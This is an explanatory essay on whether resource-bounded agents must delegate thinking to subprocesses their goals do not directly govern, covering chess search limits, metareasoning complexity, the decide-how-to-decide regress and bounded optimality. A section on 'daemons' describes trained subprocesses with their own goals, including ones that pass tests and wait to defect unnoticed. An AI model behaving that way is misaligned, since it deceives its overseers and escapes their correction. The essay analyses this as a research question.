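# Must resource-bounded agents hand thinking to subprocesses their goals do not directly govern?

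## What it means for a goal to govern an agent's thinking

A resource-bounded agent is one whose time, memory or computing power is too small to work out the best action in every case. Every known agent is of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Resource Bounded Agents*, gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wanted to check them for consistency would face about 1.4 × 10^42 cases, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to get through them. (The entry calls the cases pairs of beliefs, but the figure is 2^140, the number of ways to mark 140 beliefs true or false.)

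Agents like this rely on shortcuts such as rules of thumb, trained habits, and small searches that settle part of a question. Such an agent may have a definite goal and still be unable to test most of its thinking against that goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy have asked what guides the untested thinking, whether it continues to serve the goal, and whether parts of it could come to serve something else.

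### A chess program takes a queen

Chess is a useful first example because its goal is clear. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) explained why a machine cannot choose its moves by examining every continuation to the end of the game. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that examined one continuation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

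Shannon's program therefore searches a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches by adding up the values of the pieces: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. It plays the move that leads to the highest score, assuming the opponent always chooses the reply that lowers that score most.

Suppose a version of this program that only counts pieces is playing Black in an opening trap from the eighteenth century. It looks three half-moves ahead, a half-move being one move by one side. White has just taken a pawn with a knight, leaving the queen where a black bishop can capture it. If Black takes the queen, White's most damaging reply within the search is to take a second pawn with a bishop, giving check. The black king has only one square to move to, and the search stops there. Black has a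 queen for two pawns, a lead of seven points, and no other move comes close, so the program takes the queen. White gives the check, the king moves, and White's other knight delivers mate on the fourth half-move, one beyond the search. If Black had taken the advanced knight instead, it would have ended up a pawn down, but the game would have continued.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this kind of failure the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the scoring rule and the rule for ending the search. The count was correct for the position it scored, and the search went to the specified depth, so neither part malfunctioned.

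Winning is this program's top-level goal, the standard for judging the agent's conduct as a whole. The agent need not contain a statement of that goal. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat the utility function, their numerical version of a goal, as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and only some designs represent it internally. The piece counter and the lookahead search are subprocesses, parts of the agent's thinking that produce results for other parts to use. The counter is also a heuristic, a rule that takes little computation and gives a good enough answer most of the time.

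A goal governs a subprocess directly when the agent chooses the subprocess's steps, as it runs, by evaluating them against the goal. A chess program that followed every line to checkmate or a draw would come close to this. Governance is indirect when the goal shapes the subprocess only through its design, its selection, its budget or a check on its output. Shannon's paper describes all four. The designer picks piece values that tend to go with winning. Shannon thought it possible, but not yet practical, for a higher-level program to adjust these values later according to the results of games. The depth of the search is a budget. Before relying on a material count, the program can check whether the position has settled and search further if it has not, for instance if a piece is attacking a more valuable one.

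That last check would have saved the game above. When the three half-move search stops, a black pawn is attacking a white knight, so the program would have kept searching and found the mate. But the check is also a rule of thumb, and Shannon suggested capping the extra search at about ten moves, so the goal governs the check only indirectly, like the part it repairs.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

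The *delegation claim* is that a resource-bounded agent must let some of its thinking run without direct governance. The *escape claim* adds that some of this thinking will depart from the top-level goal in ways the agent lacks the resources to correct. The stronger *conflict claim* is that some of it will pursue a goal of its own that conflicts with the agent's. In agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that studies idealized reasoners, a subprocess with its own goal is called a "daemon".

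An agent can need to delegate some of its thinking without that thinking escaping the control of its goals. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes a rule for telling who can win from any position. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player about to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which makes every count even and puts the opponent in the losing position. Using the rule doesn't require searching ahead to the end of the game. An agent without enough computing power for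 that search would have to rely on something like this rule, and would give up nothing by doing so.

In chess, a subprocess can escape the program's goal without having a competing goal. The program could see the mate by searching one half-move deeper, but each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 30. Looking three moves ahead for each side already means examining about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes a move at Shannon's optimistic rate of one microsecond per position. Some traps will always be longer than the search. Still, the piece counter has no goal of its own, since it returns the same number for the same position whether using that number leads the program to win or lose.

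This suggests a way to tell a subprocess that is merely wrong from one that aims at something else. If a subprocess is merely wrong, its errors come from how it works and stay the same when the stakes change. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal, whatever that person stands to gain or lose. A subprocess with its own aim selects its outputs for their effects, so its errors should cluster where they serve that aim and disappear where they would hinder it. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* made much the same point about the brain, observing that the visual stream never seems to attempt a takeover and that it would be silly to call optical illusions daemons.

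The lookahead search is a more awkward case than the counter because it does select for something, namely material. One could fairly say that it pursues pieces at the expense of the game, as it did when it took the queen. But it has no representation of the programmer, the piece values or the possibility of a new version, so it cannot act to avoid a correction. If the programmer changes the value of a queen to 2, the search will use the new number from the next move on. The argument over the conflict claim is mostly about whether a subprocess could get from this condition to one in which it resists correction, and whether efficiency would push it there or away.

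### Reasoning about what to reason about

An agent that cannot evaluate every step of its thinking may still be able to decide which pieces of thinking are worth starting. Reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop is called metareasoning. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, distinguishes the ground level, where behaviour happens, from the object level, where computations select the behaviour, and the meta-level, which monitors and controls those computations. In chess, moving the bishop is at the ground level, searching for a move is at the object level, and deciding to spend another minute considering a bishop check is at the meta-level.

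Meta-level control is easier when the object level runs an anytime algorithm, one that an agent can stop at any moment and that gives better answers the longer it runs. Game programs do this by searching one half-move deep, then two, then three, keeping the best move from the last finished round. A performance profile records how the quality of the answer depends on the time allowed. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures run in order, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent keeps the best answer so far, so quality is 0 until second 2, then 0.2 until second 7, then 0.5 until second 14. If an interruption is equally likely at any time in the first 10 seconds, the sequence has an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slowest procedure has an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because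 seven times out of ten it is interrupted before it produces an answer.

Profiles are usually averages over many problems, and the profile for a single problem can look quite different. In the chess trap, the answer is "take the queen" when the program searches one, two or three half-moves ahead, and changes only at four. A program that stopped because two more rounds of search had left its choice unchanged would stop at three, one half-move short of finding the mate.

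To decide whether to keep deliberating, the agent needs the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from a computation minus a penalty for the time and other resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) treats this choice as a separate decision problem. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and at each step the agent can either perform a computation or stop deliberating and act.

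Take an agent choosing between two actions. Action A is worth 10. Action B is worth 14 or 2 with equal chance, so 8 on average, and an agent that decides at once takes A and gets 10. Finding out the true worth of B costs 1. Half the time the answer is 14 and the agent switches to B; half the time it is 2 and the agent stays with A. That averages 12, so

value of computation = 12 − 10 − 1 = 1,

and the agent should find out. If the cost were above 2 it should not. And if A were worth 15, the inquiry would gain nothing even for free, since no answer about B could change the choice.

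The calculation gets harder when computations build on one another. If the same inquiry is split into two steps that each lower the payoff by 0.5, and the first reveals nothing by itself, an agent that treats every step as its last values the first step at −0.5. It stops and takes A, although the two steps together are worth 1. Callaway and colleagues call this short-sighted policy meta-greedy. In their example, a tornado is approaching, and one simulation may not be enough for an emergency manager to rule out evacuating a city, while two would be. To avoid this mistake, an agent must weigh whole sequences of possible computations, which is often harder than making the original decision.

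To get around this, they estimated the value of a computation from a weighted sum of a few easily calculated quantities, and tuned the weights by trial on simulated decisions. On a test problem about when to stop gathering evidence, the tuned policy came within 5.19% of the optimum for every penalty on computation they tried, and beat the meta-greedy policy by 20.3% on average. That is a good result, but the goal now governs even the meta-level only indirectly, through a formula it shaped beforehand. The formula could fail on a problem unlike the ones used for tuning, much as the piece counter failed in the trap. Even exact metareasoning would only decide whether to run a simulation, and the instructions inside the simulation would still run as written.

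### How a daemon might get in

A daemon could arise in the training that made the agent, or the agent could set one running itself.

Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, describes how training could produce a reasoner with its own goals. Someone might search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then rely on it for future predictions. The search may turn up a reasoner that predicts well because it has worked out that the search keeps only good predictors. Under other conditions, it could lose that reason to predict well, and its "predictions" might then serve its own goals. Christiano did not know whether this was a real problem. Later writers use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that searches for good outputs according to some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on.

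Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes the other route. An agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may well supply a working rocket, which could suit them too, but one that carries robots built to promote their values. Taylor argues that an agent able to observe everything the aliens observe could ignore their advice and choose the best rocket on its own. The danger arises when the simulation contains facts the agent can't get any other way.

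In the discussion under the 2018 post, Christiano used "upstream" and "downstream" to describe how the daemon's goal relates to the goal that training selects for, not to distinguish these two routes. An upstream daemon pursues something that tends to bring the selected goal about. Humans are the usual example, since evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that want tasty food and friends. A downstream daemon wants something that the selected goal leads to, such as its own survival, and so pursues the selected goal as a means. In chess, a search that hunts for pieces resembles the upstream case, while a component that plays to win because only winning programs stay in use would be downstream. The aliens are also downstream, although they arrive by the agent's own doing, so the upstream/downstream distinction does not match the distinction between the two routes.

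Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones. He also thought they were much easier to deal with, because testers can try a wider range of situations and see where the two goals lead to different behavior. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass such tests and wait for a chance to defect unnoticed. Christiano acknowledged that real cases could mix the two kinds.

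### Four views

The main positions diverge at different claims. One holds that no agent can supervise all its own thinking, since supervision is also computation and some problems are provably hard. This mainly supports the delegation claim. Another, from work on bounded optimality (being the best program that a given machine can run in a given set of environments), accepts delegation and sees little loss in it, because a goal can govern thinking through design and budgets without supervision of every step. In a post on immune systems, Taylor predicts more conflict than the other positions do, with maximally efficient agents containing daemons and spending some of their resources to hold them in check. The last position questions the others' shared assumption that an agent has a single goal with parts beneath it. If the agent's apparent goal is only a compromise among its parts, it is much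 harder to say which part has strayed and what it has strayed from.

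## The view that no agent can supervise all its own thinking

Checking a piece of thinking takes more thinking. If an agent had to evaluate every step against its goal before taking it, the agent would never start, because each evaluation would have steps of its own that needed evaluating first. Any agent that thinks must therefore take at least one step unevaluated, however fast it is.

The argument is sound but proves very little, because an agent that evaluated everything except one step would satisfy its conclusion. Counting the steps that checking takes gives a better sense of scale. If checking one step takes ten steps, an agent that takes a million steps can check at most 100,000 of them. It could get more from those checks by checking steps in batches, or only where a mistake would matter. But then it has to work out where to direct its effort, which can be harder than the original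 problem.

### Five hours of computing and three cities

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. The company knows the next day's orders by midnight and needs a route for each fleet by 5 a.m. Each fleet has a default route that an anytime algorithm can improve, so the company has five hours of computing to divide among three problems. The paper assumes that the company knows exactly how much it would save on each route for any amount of computing, which no real company knows.

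With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it can save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city, which got no time in that five-hour plan. So the company can't find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to its five-hour plan, and has to compare whole combinations instead. That is easy with three cities, but with 50 there are over a quadrillion ways just to choose which ones to work on.

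Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" once it has the right evidence. Here the question is whether some division of the time saves at least a given amount, and the evidence is such a division, which the computer checks by adding up the savings. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (written P ≠ NP).

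The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-complete. A hiker has a bag that holds a total weight C and a pile of items, each with a weight and a value, and must decide whether she can pack items worth at least V. Conitzer and Sandholm turn each item of weight c and value v into an algorithm that achieves nothing for its first c steps, gains one unit of quality on each of the next v steps, and then stops improving. The agent has C + V steps and needs a total quality of V. It must spend at least V steps on gains, which leaves at most C for steps that achieve nothing. It therefore needs a set of algorithms whose initial unproductive steps total at most C and whose gains can add up to V, which is the same as the hiker's problem.

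Suppose the items have weights 3, 4 and 5 and values 4, 5 and 6, and the bag holds 7. The hiker can take the first two, which are worth 9 together. An agent with 7 + 9 = 16 steps can likewise reach quality 9 by spending 7 steps on the first algorithm and 9 on the second. No set of items worth 10 fits in the bag, and an agent with 17 steps can't reach quality 10 either.

### Choosing what to find out

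Unlike the company, the agents in Conitzer and Sandholm's other two results don't know what their computations will achieve. Their problem is hard because they must plan for answers they haven't yet seen.

One of their examples is a robot that can dig at one site or stay put. Staying put is worth 1 because it avoids digging. Site A has a one in eight chance of gold, worth 5. Site B has an even chance of silver, worth 3, and site C an even chance of copper, worth 2. The robot has five units of time. The silver test takes three and the other two tests take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times in 15. The robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, finding copper wouldn't change its choice, so it should test for gold next. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan has an expected value of about 2.28, against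 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold.

In general, even deciding where to spend the first unit of effort is NP-hard. This remains true if each option allows only one test with two possible results and every final value is −1, 0 or 1. Evaluating an option is then about as simple as it could be, so all the difficulty lies in choosing which options to evaluate.

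In the other example a robot stops at a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, each equally likely. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so unless it is certain it should walk away and get 0. It has three tests:

- It can check whether it is indoors. A yes means a staircase, and a no rules nothing out.
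- It can drop something and listen for it to land. A yes rules out a canyon, and a no rules out a staircase.
- It can see whether there is a way around the gap. A yes rules out a canyon, and a no rules nothing out.

If several answers fit the true state, each is equally likely. With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is indoors, because no other test can settle the question alone. This test has an average value of 1/3. With time for two tests, the robot should first drop something. If it hears a landing, it should then check whether it is indoors, and if it doesn't, it should look for a way around. This plan has an average value of 5/12. If the robot had started by checking whether it was indoors, a second test would have added nothing.

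This problem, which Conitzer and Sandholm considered their most significant case, is PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The proof translates a game into this problem. In the game, a player sets one variable in a logical formula, chance sets the next, and so on, and the question is whether the player has a strategy that makes the formula true at least half the time. Choosing tests has the same structure, because the agent chooses a test and then gets a result it couldn't predict.

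Most systems that reason about their own reasoning face at least one of these three problems. Conitzer and Sandholm concluded that the policies decision theory directly recommends are not always feasible, but they did not offer their results as an argument against metareasoning.

### Planning that costs more than it saves

Even a hard problem can take little computation compared with the work it controls, so the comparison matters too. Christopher Lin and colleagues made this comparison in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) for agents that plan while the world keeps changing. One example is a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. More planning would produce a better decision, but it uses power and the storm gets closer.

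In their model, the agent can interrupt its planner, and at each moment it either follows the planner's current recommendation or thinks. The best choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planner has got, so the metareasoning problem needs a separate state for every combination of the two. On a grid of 10,000 squares, the size used in their experiments, a planner that ran for a million steps would give 10 billion combinations.

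Christopher Lin and colleagues proved that the time needed to solve this larger problem is at most polynomial in the time the planner takes to finish, so metareasoning is not fundamentally harder than planning. They still called optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", and their proof makes it fairly clear why. The method it uses runs the planner to completion, records every state the planner passes through, and then works out when the agent should have stopped, by which time the plan is already finished. They allow that a shortcut may exist for a particular planner, but an agent can't count on one without further assumptions about how the planner works.

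The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of thinking will change the planner's state. Without that knowledge, the agent must learn these effects from experience, which makes the problem even harder. And because metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than the planning itself, the agent must divide its time between the two. Deciding how to divide that time also takes computation, and doing it well would require solving a further allocation problem.

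### Deciding how to decide

Economists and philosophers call this the regress of deciding how to decide. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, started from a problem in economics. Economists wanted to explain imperfect choices by supposing that people use the best decision procedure their limited time and effort allow. But if people choose actions imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, then for the same reason they should imperfectly choose their decision procedures, and the procedures for choosing those.

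In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or a payment that depends on a 500-digit number. The payment is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. This rule determines which option is better, but the agent can understand the rule without knowing which to take. It could try to test the number, but it may be unsure whether its calculator can handle one that long. It could then buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each attempt to remove a doubt creates a new option, which the agent may also have doubts about.

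Everyone stops deciding how to decide at some level. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Hanti Lin (2014) takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop. Replies differ in whether they try to give the agent a reason to stop at some level or to show that the endless levels do no harm even if they exist.

Lipman's reply is of the second sort. He starts with the set of possible actions and adds the procedures for choosing among them, then the procedures for choosing among those procedures, and so on. He asks whether this process ever reaches a set that another round would not change. Such a set would contain every option the agent has, including every way of resolving its doubts about the options.

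The finite levels together still leave out some procedures. One example investigates a doubt from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on forever. Because it draws on every level, it belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues into the transfinite, adding a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and so on through the infinite ordinals. He assumes a limit on how many separate doubts a single computation can draw on. Without some such limit, there would always be more computations than the description of the agent's uncertainty could cover, and no final set could exist. The limit ensures that a long enough sequence of levels reaches a point where any procedure one could build from the levels so far already appears at one of them, so the next level adds nothing. The finite levels are enough for agents with a fixed limit on the number of computations,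 finitely many possible results from each, and finitely many doubts that each can draw on. These conditions seem to describe any physical machine fairly well.

This makes it consistent for an economist to model a limited agent as choosing the best option in the final set, but it doesn't give the agent a way to find that option. Lipman says explicitly that the modeller, not the agent, goes through the sequence, and his proof shows that the final set exists but not how to construct it. The agent picks whatever looks best to it, and Lipman allows that this impression may be "seriously flawed". He also notes that no procedure in the final set can resolve the uncertainty about itself. So the regress doesn't undermine the theory, but the agent still relies on a first impression that it hasn't checked by deliberating, which is very nearly the delegation claim.

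Hanti Lin's solution stops the regress after finitely many steps. An agent may stop once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than taking an available action. This fits how people behave, and it doesn't require anyone to survey an infinite hierarchy. But something has to register whether more deliberation is obviously better, and if that judgement needed its own deliberation, the regress would start again.

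Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, doubts that anyone faces the whole hierarchy. Someone saving for retirement must decide how much to save, perhaps how to make that decision, and perhaps whether to reconsider that method. Thorstad treats these as separate problems, each with its own best answer given the time and effort it takes. An agent faces only the levels at which it has options, and the best amount of twelfth-order deliberation may be none. The regress does no harm because an agent can solve the problem at one level without first solving those above it.

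He finds the alternatives less convincing. The further Lipman's hierarchy extends, the less it resembles a problem that a limited agent could face. The philosopher Jon Elster proposes stopping at some level and settling for an action that is good enough. But the agent still needs a standard for "good enough" and an order in which to search, and it can deliberate about both.

Thorstad thinks that sensible supervision of one's own thinking lets some mistakes through. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They relied on a sloppy shortcut, but on Thorstad's view their supervision may still have been rational. Explicit calculation takes a lot of effort, and they could catch every bad shortcut only by overriding all their shortcuts, including the good ones. He also reports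 an increasingly popular view that people do much of this supervising through feelings that arise as they think, without forming any beliefs about their own reasoning. If that is right, people supervise their thinking using signals they don't check.

None of these replies gives an agent a way to supervise all its thinking. Lipman's relies on unvetted perceptions, Hanti Lin's relies on an unvetted judgement that it is time to stop, and Thorstad's leaves the higher levels unsupervised.

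### How hard is hard?

The complexity results need more caution than the regress does, and the one about dividing time among algorithms is the weakest. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that it establishes only weak NP-completeness, because knapsack itself is only weakly NP-complete. Such problems are hard when the numbers in them are extremely large but manageable when the numbers are moderate. The newspaper company, for example, could plan in whole minutes. There are 45,451 ways to divide 300 minutes among three cities, and a computer could try them all in a fraction of a second. Rounding each city's share up to a whole minute adds less than three minutes in total, and it never reduces savings, because savings never fall as computing time rises. The best whole-minute plan for five hours is therefore at least as good as the best exact plan for four hours and 57 minutes.

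If the company instead schedules single steps of computation, the standard exact method for problems of this type would use far more computing than it was dividing up, because the number of operations it takes grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent can therefore plan its thinking with little computing in large blocks, but not step by step. The company's goal determines how many minutes the routing program gets, and within those minutes the program runs as written.

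The hardness also disappears if returns always diminish, with each extra hour on a city saving no more than the hour before. The company could then give each successive hour to whichever city would gain most from it, and adding a sixth hour would not change how the first five were allocated. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that returns tend to diminish, but usually not throughout. Many algorithms have a setup phase that yields nothing. Others improve a route by small exchanges until none helps, then switch to larger exchanges and start gaining again.

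Hardness theorems also concern the worst case and the exact optimum, and an agent may need neither. Fast methods for the knapsack problem can come within any chosen margin of the best packing, such as one percent. In the digging example, the robot loses at most about two percent by starting with the wrong test. Christopher Lin and colleagues found that metareasoners that look only one step of thinking ahead worked well in most of their test worlds.

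Mistakes matter more for the robot at the gap. If it starts with the best single test, it loses a fifth of the value it could have had. In an easier version of the problem, where each test has only one possible answer in each state of the world, Conitzer and Sandholm's proof uses cases in which the agent gains something only if it finds a perfect series of tests. A fast method that guaranteed even one percent of the best result would have to find the perfect series whenever there was one, and that is NP-hard. These cases depend on partial knowledge being worthless. Where it has some value, approximation may be easier.

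Computer scientists are less certain than they used to be about how long NP-hard problems must take in the worst case. Many used to believe the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula whose clauses each join three terms with "or". According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Each added variable would then multiply this minimum by the same factor.

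OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, has a running time of roughly

2^(n × log log n / √log n),

leaving aside a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the core algorithm came from an internal Claude model working without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

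So NP-hardness no longer suggests fully exponential time. If P ≠ NP, it still means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The refutation has changed nothing so far for any actual agent, because the improvement grows so slowly with the size of the input. With a million variables, log log n / √log n (using base 2) is still about 0.97, so the exponent has hardly shrunk. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

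P versus NP remains open. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 other mathematical problems, but Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to a solution. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed, and a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. He counts neither as a proof. The first reason should carry less weight now, since people had also failed for years to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

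The delegation claim would hold even if P = NP. Choosing computations well would then take polynomial time in the cases that belong to NP, but that can still be longer than the thinking being managed takes, as it is for the rover. The regress argument would also hold, because it relies only on the fact that evaluating a step of thinking takes further steps.

### From unsupervised to astray

The delegation claim is therefore about as secure as claims in this area get, partly because so little is needed to make it true. It is true even of an agent that uses a sorting routine an engineer has proved correct in advance. The agent still runs the routine without directly governing it, but this is no cause for worry.

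This alone does not establish the escape claim, because unsupervised thinking can be right, as the Nim rule always is. An agent can also check a result without following the steps that led to it. The newspaper company could accept a schedule from any program and confirm in moments that it saves 4, but it can't always confirm as quickly that no other schedule would save more.

The hardness results come closest to supporting escape in that gap. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for an NP-hard allocation problem will miss the best answer in some cases, and an agent without time for a slower method can't correct the error. But those cases may never arise in the agent's surroundings, and if they do, the loss may be as small as the digging robot's. The theorems also use a questionable standard, the best possible allocation, which the agent could not have computed. Work on bounded optimality instead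 compares the agent with the best program its machine could run. By that standard, an agent that misses the best allocation may still have done as well as it could.

The bat-and-ball problem gives better support for escape, since people do use that shortcut, it gives the wrong answer, and checking every such answer would take too much effort. But this depends on which shortcuts humans use and how much effort checking takes. It doesn't follow from the impossibility of full supervision, and another agent with better shortcuts might make far fewer such errors.

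None of this supports the conflict claim. A routing program that is given an hour too many doesn't benefit from the extra time and did nothing to get it. In Lipman's model, a single set of preferences ranks the actions, the procedures for choosing actions, and the procedures for choosing those procedures. The theorems would also hold for a machine made entirely of lookup tables. To show that unsupervised thinking leads to a subprocess with its own aims, one would have to explain how the subprocess comes to select its outputs for their effects. Lack of supervision doesn't explain this, though it would make such a subprocess harder to notice.

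## The view that a goal can govern through design and budgets

Russell and Subramanian worked out what it means to judge an agent against the best program its machine could run. They argued that a designer controls only the program that generates an agent's actions and computations, not each action or computation separately. If no other program would have served the goal better on the same machine, the goal governs the agent's thinking as well as it could on that machine, even if the program never refers to the goal.

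### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian reached this position after finding three other standards of rationality inadequate. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started thinking. This is possible but of little use, since a chess program can meet the standard while taking 10^50 times too long to move. A *metalevel rational* agent carries out the best combination of computation and action for each decision. This standard ignores the computation needed to find that combination, which Conitzer and Sandholm's results suggest can be very large.

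*Bounded optimality* asks only for the best program. Let M be a machine, L the finite set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = the program l in L that maximizes V(l, M, E).

At least one program always meets this standard, because L is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them would get the best expected results in tournament chess against grandmasters, though nobody knows which.

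The program need not represent the utility function, weigh one computation against another, or reason at all. A lookup table would qualify if it did well enough. So the definition presupposes delegation.

The escape claim is true of a bounded-optimal chess program, which would still fall into some traps because guarding against every long one would use up time it needs for other moves. A defender of bounded optimality can accept this and reply that no other program would have scored better overall. The disagreement is then about whether the departures caused any loss that a better design could have avoided.

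### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for some very simple agents and proved that it was optimal. Such an agent runs a fixed sequence of decision rules until it receives a deadline signal, then acts on the answer from the best rule that has finished. The designer treats each rule as a black box with two numbers, its quality (the expected reward from following its answer) and its running time.

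The rules in the earlier example have (quality, seconds) of (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7), and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. Running them in order is worth 0.25, while running only the seven-second rule is worth 0.21. But the five-second rule alone finishes before half of all deadlines, so it is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other choice does better, so the full sequence and the five-second rule alone are both bounded-optimal.

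The tie arises because each rule's quality is exactly a tenth of its running time. With a deadline like this one, running a quick rule before a slow one helps if the quick rule has more quality per second. Suppose the two-second rule had a quality of 0.5. Running it alone would be worth 0.40, and running it and then the seven-second rule would be worth 0.42.

Russell and Subramanian found a larger gain in a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrived. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40, and the slower networks were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

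Finding the best sequence takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the square of the number of rules times their total running time, or about 1.3 million for the 40 networks. The designer does this once, and the sorter then uses the result for every letter. The approach avoids the regress of deciding how to decide because the designer, who has more time, does all the metareasoning in advance.

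A designer may not know how urgent the agent's decisions will be. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program for this case, though it needs a machine four times as fast. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules above, it would do nothing in the first round, run the two-second rule in the second and third, and run the seven-second rule in the fourth.

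The factor of four comes from the doubling. For any deadline of t seconds, the first round with a budget of at least t has a budget of less than 2t, and the rounds up to and including it total less than 4t. A machine four times as fast finishes them before t. So whenever the deadline comes, the universal program has an answer at least as good as a purpose-built program would have produced on the slower machine. In the example, it reaches quality 0.7 after 11 seconds of work, which takes the faster machine 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, an agent that runs the two-second rule and then the five-second rule is still at 0.2 until second 7.

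The universal program needs either a signal at the deadline or a target quality at which to stop. It also works only if changes in urgency do not affect the ranking of actions. An agent running it can cope with having less time to pursue its goal, but not with being given a different goal.

So far the designer has known how good each rule is. Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 7 covers rules that a learning algorithm has found from examples. A learned rule may fall short of the best rule with the same running time by up to ε, and the estimate of its quality may be wrong by up to ε_q. If the designer picks the sequence that looks best on those estimates, then

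V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

The agent acts on one rule's answer at a time, so its loss from the rules' shortfalls is their average rather than their sum, and is at most ε. The estimation error counts twice because the estimate may be ε_q too high for the chosen sequence and ε_q too low for a better one. If ε is 0.03 and ε_q is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.05, regardless of how many rules it has.

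Adding rules makes the bound less certain. If each rule has a 0.1% chance of exceeding ε and each estimate has a 0.1% chance of exceeding ε_q, the bound holds for a thirty-rule sequence with probability above 94%.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the view. The learned rules run without direct governance, and the designer doesn't have to understand how any of them works, but the theorem limits how much the agent can lose by relying on them.

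### Dividing time among modules

Unlike the rules in that model, the parts of most real systems use one another's results. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) gives the example of a speech recognizer in which one module classifies the speaker's gender and accent, another suggests what the speaker may have said, and a third checks which suggestions make linguistic sense. Only the final answer counts toward the goal, and time spent on one module leaves less for the others.

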